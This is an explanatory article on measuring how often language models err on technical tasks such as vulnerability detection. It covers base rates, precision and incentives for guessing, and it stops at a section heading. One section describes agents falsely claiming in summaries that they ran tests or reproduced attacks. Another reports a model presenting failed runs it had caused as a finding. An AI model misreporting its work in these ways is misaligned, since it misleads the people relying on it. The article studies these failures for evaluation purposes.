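# Judging whether a language model can do a hard technical task, and catching its plausible errors

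## The problem and the measures used to describe it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text and code and writes text in reply to a request. Engineers and scientists now give these models work that used to need a specialist, such as looking for security flaws in software or checking a proof. Many of the answers are correct and useful, but others are wrong and read just like the correct ones. Anyone who wants to rely on a model for this work needs to know how often it errs, in which direction, and how to spot its errors.

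Security is a good field for studying this question because people can often test whether a claimed attack works. *The state of AI for security*, a September 2026 article from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, gives a simple example. A programmer has written a small web function in Flask, a Python toolkit for websites. The function uses what a visitor types to search a database. A model reviews the code and reports an SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites, but the attack cannot work.

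SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. An injection succeeds when the program builds its command by joining the visitor's text onto it:

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. The function in the AWS case avoids this with a parameterised query, which looks roughly like this:

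```
execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database receives the command with a placeholder in it, and the visitor's text separately. It searches for that text as a name and never runs it as a command.

The same report would be correct for the unsafe version of the function. *Secure coding for web applications* (2025) includes a case study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, examined an unsafe login function. GPT-4 correctly identified the injection vulnerability, explained how an attacker would exploit it and recommended placeholders. Most of that answer could appear unchanged in a false report on the safe function. Only the recommendation would look odd, because the safe function already uses placeholders.

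A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, here the code and the request to review it. A model that answers a single prompt has to judge the function from what the prompt contains. An agent is a model that works in a loop, opening files, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits the work and checks results. AWS deliberately tested models without scaffolds on cases like the Flask function, so its figures describe one reading of the code by the model alone.

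A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, as opposed to an ordinary bug. Many confirmed vulnerabilities receive an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Researchers use these entries when they need flaws that are already on record. The lack of a CVE is weak evidence against a report, though. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that developers fix many real flaws silently, without requesting an entry.

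### Why the usual signs fail

The false report on the Flask function is a plausible error, meaning a wrong output whose form, detail and tone give a competent reader no sign that it is wrong. The report names a real class of attack, points to the line where user input reaches the database, and uses the right vocabulary. A reader can refute it only by checking how the code passes the value.

Experienced readers could once stop early if a vulnerability report muddled the terminology or didn't identify the input that triggered the flaw, because the writer had probably not understood the program. Good writing was weaker evidence of understanding, but it still counted, because explaining a flaw clearly took much the same knowledge as finding one. According to Ding and colleagues, well-written reports did often go with careful analysis and reproducible findings, but language models have weakened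 that connection by letting anyone produce a report in the conventional form. Mathematicians describe the same loss. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, told Live Science, for *Proof by intimidation*, that bad mathematicians also used to write badly and emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

Static analysers, which examine source code by fixed rules without running it, made the same mistake before language models existed. They report patterns that surrounding code has made harmless. *ZeroFalse* (2025) discusses a test program from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The program puts the user's input in a list between two harmless strings, deletes the first item, and reads the second of the two that remain, which is always harmless. The widely used analyser CodeQL still reports SQL injection, because it can trace a path from the user's input through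 the list to the query. *ZeroFalse* attributes such alerts partly to the design of analysers, which often treat every path through a program as possible so as not to miss a real flaw.

*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) covers 500 alerts that reviewers had confirmed as false. CodeQL had usually matched the pattern it was built to find. In the largest group of alerts, other code prevented the harm, and in the next largest, the flagged code was outside the part of the product that an attacker could reach. One alert flagged code in Apache Tika, a tool for extracting text from documents. The code did build SQL by joining strings, but only inside an offline evaluation tool that took no untrusted input.

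A CodeQL alert gives an engineer a rule name, a location and perhaps a trace of the data, and the engineer knows from experience that the rule is broad. A model's report also includes an argument, which may describe the attacker, the steps and the damage. Each of these can be true in general but false for the program in question. Ding and colleagues think such reports are harder to dismiss than ordinary false alarms because a quick inspection finds nothing wrong.

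### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

If the writing does not separate right answers from wrong ones, somebody has to count. When a model gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a function contains a vulnerability, there are four possible outcomes:

- **True positive (TP):** the function has a flaw and the model reports it.
- **False negative (FN):** the function has a flaw and the model calls it safe or does not mention it.
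- **False positive (FP):** the function is safe and the model reports a flaw, as in the Flask case.
- **True negative (TN):** the function is safe and the model reports nothing.

From the counts of these outcomes follow the usual measures:

```
Recall              = TP / (TP + FN)
False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
Precision           = TP / (TP + FP)
Base rate           = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
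```

Recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. Some papers give the false negative rate instead, which is 1 minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the model flags. Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct, which is what an engineer reading them wants to know. The base rate is the share of all functions in the code that are flawed, regardless of what the model reports.

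People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of reports that are false. Suppose a model examines 1,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It correctly reports 9 of the flawed functions and wrongly reports 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of its 108 reports are right, so its precision is about 8%.

Now give the same model 1,000 functions of which 500 are flawed.

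| | 10 flawed in 1,000 | 500 flawed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 9 | 450 |
| False negatives | 1 | 50 |
| False positives | 99 | 50 |
| True negatives | 891 | 450 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 90% |

The model has not changed, and neither have its recall, its false positive rate or its accuracy. Only the mix of code is different. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general relation. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, it is:

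```
Precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

When flaws are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, and false alarms from the many safe functions can outnumber the real findings. At a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, the model would reach 90% precision only if it flagged no more than about one of the 990 safe functions. That is a false positive rate of roughly 0.1%, a hundred times lower than in the example.

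A tool therefore looks more precise on a test set where half the samples are flawed than it would on ordinary code, where most functions are presumably safe. AWS's test set is roughly half flawed and half safe, and AWS regards false positive and false negative rates below 10% as the minimum for production use. The model in the worked example is right at that limit, yet eleven of every twelve reports it makes on the mostly safe code are wrong. With a simple prompt, most of the models that AWS tested had a precision in the mid-50s, hardly better than the 50% they would have had by flagging everything. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would mean a precision of little more than 1%. This figure doesn't predict precision in everyday work, because AWS chose safe samples that look dangerous and ordinary code is probably easier.

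Neglecting the base rate is an old problem in computer security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. When they surveyed the researchers whose papers they had reviewed, 77% of those who answered agreed that security papers frequently neglect the base rate.

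Accuracy hides this problem. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls all of 100 code samples safe when one is vulnerable. The model is 99% accurate but useless, because it misses the only vulnerable sample. Its accuracy would even be higher than that of the model in the table above, which finds nine out of ten flaws.

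More elaborate scores can mislead in the same way. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and a weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the safe and attack classes, weighted by class size. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), some models reached a weighted F1 of about 0.97 on a data set with few attacks, although about 57% of the events they flagged were false alarms. On a nearly balanced data set, the weighted F1 and the F1 for attacks alone were almost the same.

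### What each error costs

Improving recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. Which matters more depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran several tools on Java projects with known vulnerabilities. The results below are for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Semgrep, like CodeQL, is a static analyser.

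| Tool | Warnings | Known flaws found, of 49 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63 | 37 | 75.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 118 | 44 | 89.8% | 37.3% |
| CodeQL | 199 | 16 | 32.7% | 8.0% |
| Semgrep | 2,075 | 6 | 12.2% | 0.3% |

Both agents did far better than the older tools on both measures. The choice between the agents is less obvious, because Claude Code found seven more flaws than Codex but also gave 48 more warnings that matched no known flaw. The precision figures credit only the 49 known flaws, so a warning about a real flaw outside that list would count as an error. Finding seven more flaws may well justify 48 fruitless checks for hospital software, but might not for a small software library maintained by a volunteer.

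A false positive takes up an expert's time. If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, the 108 reports in the worked example take 108 hours, or twelve hours for every real flaw. AWS also mentions that teams begin to distrust the findings that matter when they see too many false alarms. An engineer who has dismissed thirty bad reports in a row may dismiss the next one unread, and miss a real flaw if that report was correct.

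A false negative does no immediate harm, but it leaves a flaw in code that people believe somebody has checked, so they have less reason to look there again. In the worked example, the model passes 892 functions as safe, and one of them is flawed. The chance that a passed function contains a flaw is therefore 1 in 892, down from 1 in 100 before the check. False negatives are also harder to count than false positives. An engineer who investigates a report can discover that it is a false positive, but a missed flaw produces no report, so researchers can measure recall only on code whose flaws they already know.

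A list of successes therefore cannot settle whether a tool is any good. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release to the public. The company described thousands of finds and reported that its security contractors agreed with the model 89% of the time on how severe the flaws were. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie did not dispute the finds but objected that nobody outside could tell how often the model had flagged sound code. Without the number of false alarms in the unfiltered output, a reader cannot work out the model's precision or how much skilled labour went into sorting the output.

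### Uneven capability

Good results on one task are also weaker evidence about the next task for a language model than for a human expert, because models succeed at some tasks and fail at others that people judge equally hard or easier. The popular name for this unevenness, the "jagged frontier", comes from a September 2023 working paper on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts the results. On a product development exercise, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a brand strategy case, where the decisive clue was in interview notes, 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper, said in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful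 Thing, December 2025) that he and his co-authors had invented the term and that the unevenness remained. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy part of the credit for spreading the term.

The same unevenness appears within vulnerability detection. In the Java tests by Li and colleagues, Codex found 39 of 50 resource leaks, where a program fails to release a file or connection after use. But it found 2 of 11 command injections, a textbook flaw closely related to SQL injection.

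## Why models give confident wrong answers

Uneven capability would do less harm if models' answers indicated when a task was beyond them. Models can write "I don't know", but they often give a definite answer with little basis for it. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

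### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, put much of the blame on how developers grade models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the average score however small p is.

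*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple choice, because even a random guess is sometimes right. A verdict on whether a function contains a flaw has only two possible answers. On a test set like the one AWS used, where about half the functions are flawed, random guessing would average half a point per question. A model that said the verdict depended on code it had not seen would earn nothing under this rule, although a careful engineer might well give the same answer.

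The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. Suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and that "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when its average score is above 0:

```
p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0
p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t      (multiply both sides by 1 − t)
p − p×t > t − p×t
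p > t
```

To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 60% chance, it loses an average of 0.6 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6), whereas under ordinary grading it would gain an average of 0.6. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version for the journal Nature, corrects the error.

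Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In SWE-bench, one of the nine, models repair real software and score only if their change passes the tests. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

Grading models only by how many answers they get right can favor the one a user would rank lower. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

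Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations to grading and their origin to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. A model can learn spelling patterns from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about them. They prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the error rate could be higher with real text. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory counted any statement absent from the source documents as a hallucination, whether or not it was true.

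A model can get a security verdict wrong for the same reason it gets a birthday wrong, because it lacks a fact. It may never have seen some obscure library, for example. But anyone who traces the visitor's text through the Flask function can work out that the query is safe. Kalai's letter-counting example is closer to this case. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the question contained the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

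### Tests of the guessing argument

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether ordinary grading would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

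| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and its error rate by 30. Most users would presumably welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining.

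The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they taught the models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticises the 2025 paper for naming both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes without separating them empirically. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also distinguishes between choosing among finished models by their benchmark scores and using a benchmark as the reward in training, and only the second changes the model directly.

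Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) provide the best evidence on training in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When only right answers earned a reward, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty between 1 and 5 for errors, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

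On harder mathematics problems, with a somewhat larger model, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it also cut the share of problems solved from about 89% to about 63%. A penalty of 1 gave a better balance, with 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewarded models for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. These experiments support the claim that the scoring rule in training causes guessing, at least in small models, where researchers have the resources to vary it.

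Stating the penalty in the prompt, without changing the training, works much less well. In the Nature experiment, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 their average scores without the safeguard were still negative. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Mohamadi and colleagues found almost no response to the penalty. They gave 11 models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, and announced penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong. The two results may differ because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, where it is more obvious that a model lacks the answer.

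Kalai and colleagues concede some weaknesses in their proposal. People rarely tell a model how confident it must be before it answers. The scheme also doesn't account for hedged answers or distinguish small errors from serious ones. A vulnerability report can point to the right line but be wrong about what an attacker could do there, and a single mark for the whole report would hide that error.

### Training on human approval

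Many requests have no answer that a program can score, so developers also train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same request. A second model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method works as long as the people can tell which response is better. A rater who does not know how parameterised queries work might easily prefer a detailed but false report of SQL injection to a short, correct reply that finds nothing wrong. A rater who already suspects a flaw has another reason to prefer the report, because it matches that suspicion.

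Admitting ignorance also scores badly under this method because, as Mohamadi and colleagues note, raters may see it as unhelpful. Replacing the human rater with a language model does not solve the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), model judges favour longer answers even when those answers contain errors, and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

Measurements of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, fit this account. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, GPT-4 was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Human approval may not be the specific cause, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026)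 cites work that attributes overconfidence to training on rewards in general and finds that models trained to imitate examples stay better calibrated.

Approval training also removes errors. Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. An educated rater can recognise those errors, but would have to read the code to catch a false report on the Flask function.

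### Familiar patterns

The Flask function resembles many textbook examples of SQL injection. A model trained on those examples may call the function vulnerable because of the resemblance, without working through the detail that makes it safe.

Lee's study shows how strong such a resemblance can be, though it doesn't involve code. Three community college students answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about ice hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to three labels with the writers' ages and sexes, and to state their confidence. Random matching would get a third of the labels right on average.

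| Model | Labels right | Mean stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer assigned to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

The three weakest models did no better than chance, yet all three were more confident than the best model, two of them by about 20 points. Their errors were systematic because they took formal writing as a sign of age. In another version of the test, Lee added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers may adapt to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. One model improved by 21 points and another reached a perfect or nearly perfect score, but the three weakest showed no detectable improvement.

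Lee chose the three texts in this small case study because they defy the stereotype. Nothing in them proves how old the writers were, so it is reasonable to guess that a formal writer is an adult, but a mistake to be confident about it. The Flask function differs because its code settles the answer. Even so, the study suggests that some models need only a reminder to look past the familiar pattern, while others don't benefit from one.

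A model can also repeat an error of this kind whenever someone asks the same question. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked the open model Gemma 3 27B for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, and it consistently gave the wrong title. On school mathematics problems, they found that disagreement between repeated or reworded attempts was a weak guide to which answers were wrong. They suggest that the models were confidently following incorrect reasoning.

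### Explanations that do not show how the model decided

The reasons a model gives for a verdict may not be what led to it, because the model writes them the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by producing likely text. In the Flask case, "the function passes user input to a database query" sounds alarming, but it is just as true of the safe version.

Lee also revealed the right labels after most of the matching tests and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident of the six, yet it mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. Lee counted these mentions by searching for words, which is a rough measure of what an explanation means. Someone who read only the explanations would think the model understood the error very well. Because the models had already seen the right labels, their explanations aren't evidence of what happened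 during the matching, but they do show that a model can describe an error fluently without being any good at avoiding it.

Mohamadi and colleagues report that models sometimes express uncertainty in the reasoning they write before answering, but answer anyway. A user who sees only the answer has no sign of that uncertainty.

Written reasoning can help a model answer correctly and help a reader check the answer. DeepSeek-R1 counted the letters correctly because it spelled out the word before answering, and a reader could check each letter. Similarly, an explanation of code is useful when it contains steps that someone can check against the code, such as the exact line where the program joins the visitor's text to the query, a line the safe Flask function doesn't have.

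### Reports of work that an agent did not do

Agents can also make plausible errors when they report their own work. An agent usually writes a summary at the end of a task, and it may claim there that it ran the tests and they all passed when it never ran them. A security agent may likewise claim to have reproduced an attack that it only described. Such claims are particularly misleading because readers would normally rely on these checks to settle their doubts.

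The guessing argument is a reason to expect false reports, but it doesn't show how often they occur. On a benchmark such as SWE-bench, an agent that reports it couldn't fix the program scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken fix and calls it finished. If a person or another model grades the summary without looking at the work, claiming that a test passed can raise the grade.

Some evidence suggests that a habit of always answering carries over to tool use. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a result by Yin that links training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or calls one it does not have. The training rewarded numerical answers and never rewarded declining to answer. The paper interprets the result as a sign that the model had learned to produce something even when it should have declined.

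A model's false claim that it ran a test should be easier to catch than its misreading of code. The scaffold around an agent can log every command, so a reader can check whether the test run is there.

### How often leading models guess

The most detailed recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and software engineering. It tests factual recall, so its results are only indirect evidence about how a model behaves when it is given code.

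The company's hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, when it could have abstained or given a partial answer:

```
Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)
```

A separate net score adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. By the rule derived above, answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right is over 50%.

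In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmark, answering 79% of questions correctly with a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those figures imply that it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 in 100 questions it didn't get right, was therefore roughly 57%. Even the best-scoring model gave a wrong answer more often than not when it didn't know the right one. About one in eight of the answers it gave was wrong.

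Other models guess much less. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had hallucination rates of 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next with 8%. A model therefore doesn't have to be large to abstain when it should, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* lists the opposite belief as a common misconception. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%.

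Stronger models give fewer wrong answers in one sense, because they know more. The best net score in Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results was 33, about half of Fable 5.2's score. The company removed easy questions in October, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement was probably larger. But Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the record Claude Fable 5 set in June came from accuracy, not a low hallucination rate.

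Users can't assume that a newer model will abstain more often than the old one when it lacks the answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a fall in hallucination rate from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had a better overall score than Opus 4.8, answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

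Hallucination rates also depend heavily on who measures them and how. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed Astra's rate as 4.2% in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% later the same day. It also lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Astra hallucinated about a fifth as often as Sol according to OpenAI's revised figures, but a little over half as often according to Artificial Analysis.

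## From benchmark scores to a trial on one's own task

A hallucination rate measures only one kind of error, and people choosing a model usually want to know how good it is overall, so several organisations combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on it. But when Epoch graded both on the kind of work its own staff do, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

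### What a general score averages over

The simplest composite score is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index* gives 30% of the weight to engineering knowledge and 20% each to science and reasoning. Agentic coding, where the model works as an agent on programming tasks, gets 15%, and so does agentic knowledge work. Since knowledge counts twice as much as coding, 10 extra points for knowledge make up for 20 missing points in coding. Two invented models illustrate this:

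| | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering knowledge | 30% | 70 | 60 |
| Agentic coding | 15% | 40 | 60 |
| The other three parts | 55% | 60 | 60 |
| Composite score | | 60 | 60 |

A company that wants an agent to repair software should choose Model B, but the composite gives it no reason to.

Epoch's index works differently. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. In its usual form, the curve is:

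```
Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))
```

C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and s sets how steeply scores rise with C. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A model gets a higher C by doing better on harder benchmarks. Two models with the same C have the same expected score on every benchmark, but their actual results scatter around those expected scores. C doesn't show this scatter, which someone with a particular job in mind needs to know about.

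Epoch AI recovers part of this information by calculating separate values for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall performs as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general value of 160, and less well elsewhere.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. But in software engineering, Astra scored 164, against 167 for Fable 5.1. A software team that chose the overall leader would have picked the model that scored lower in its own field.

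Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude models. The weakness in mathematics may have been shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general values. Even this breakdown is coarse, because software engineering includes writing new code, repairing old code and judging whether a query is safe, and a model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

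The choice of tasks can also change how models rank. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields where it expects leading models to matter most, including chip design, law and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch's work. They still called Astra bad at software engineering.

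Some of the lost points on that benchmark come from refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI run safety classifiers that block requests that look dangerous, and the benchmark scores a blocked task as a failure. Kan and his co-authors therefore published a second ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit for incomplete answers. They think either ranking could be considered correct. The first is more relevant to a security team, which can't use a model that refuses its work, but a law firm could ignore those refusals.

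### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best agents of the time to do three tasks from his own or his colleagues' past work. The agents failed all three. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one of the results, an article that looked fine but had stylistic and factual problems.

Epoch tried this again on a larger scale in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks each in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

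Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it would require from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that two thirds of the work is done.

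A model can meet most of a rubric's requirements on average and still rarely complete the whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 82% per requirement, the figure is only 14%. Real requirements are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

One failure was the kind of plausible error that would most worry a research group. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the write-up would have been misled about the tested models, and could have found the cause only by checking the settings.

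Fable 5.1's characteristic failure was easier to see. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed so much information into a graphic that it communicated little, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The leading models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on designing experiments or interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

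The November round included the newer versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would accept from a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

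The two rounds show the limits of the general index. In October the index had GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, later used a new statistical method and gave a 99% probability that Astra was the more capable of the two. Yet the two models tied on Epoch's own tasks. Their successors then roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the tasks. The 99% applies to the models' places on the index, and a buyer could easily mistake it for confidence about how they would do on a particular job.

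Epoch's test has weaknesses. It averages 11 equally weighted tasks, so changing one result from complete failure to complete success would raise the average by 9 points. Each model also attempted each task only once, so a failure could mean that it can't do the task or that it had a bad run. Two unlucky tasks could explain the 17-point gap, though one could not. Most importantly, the scores measure performance only on Epoch's work. A company that reviews web applications has no more reason to adopt Epoch's ranking than Epoch had to adopt its index's ranking.

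### What people infer from a few tries

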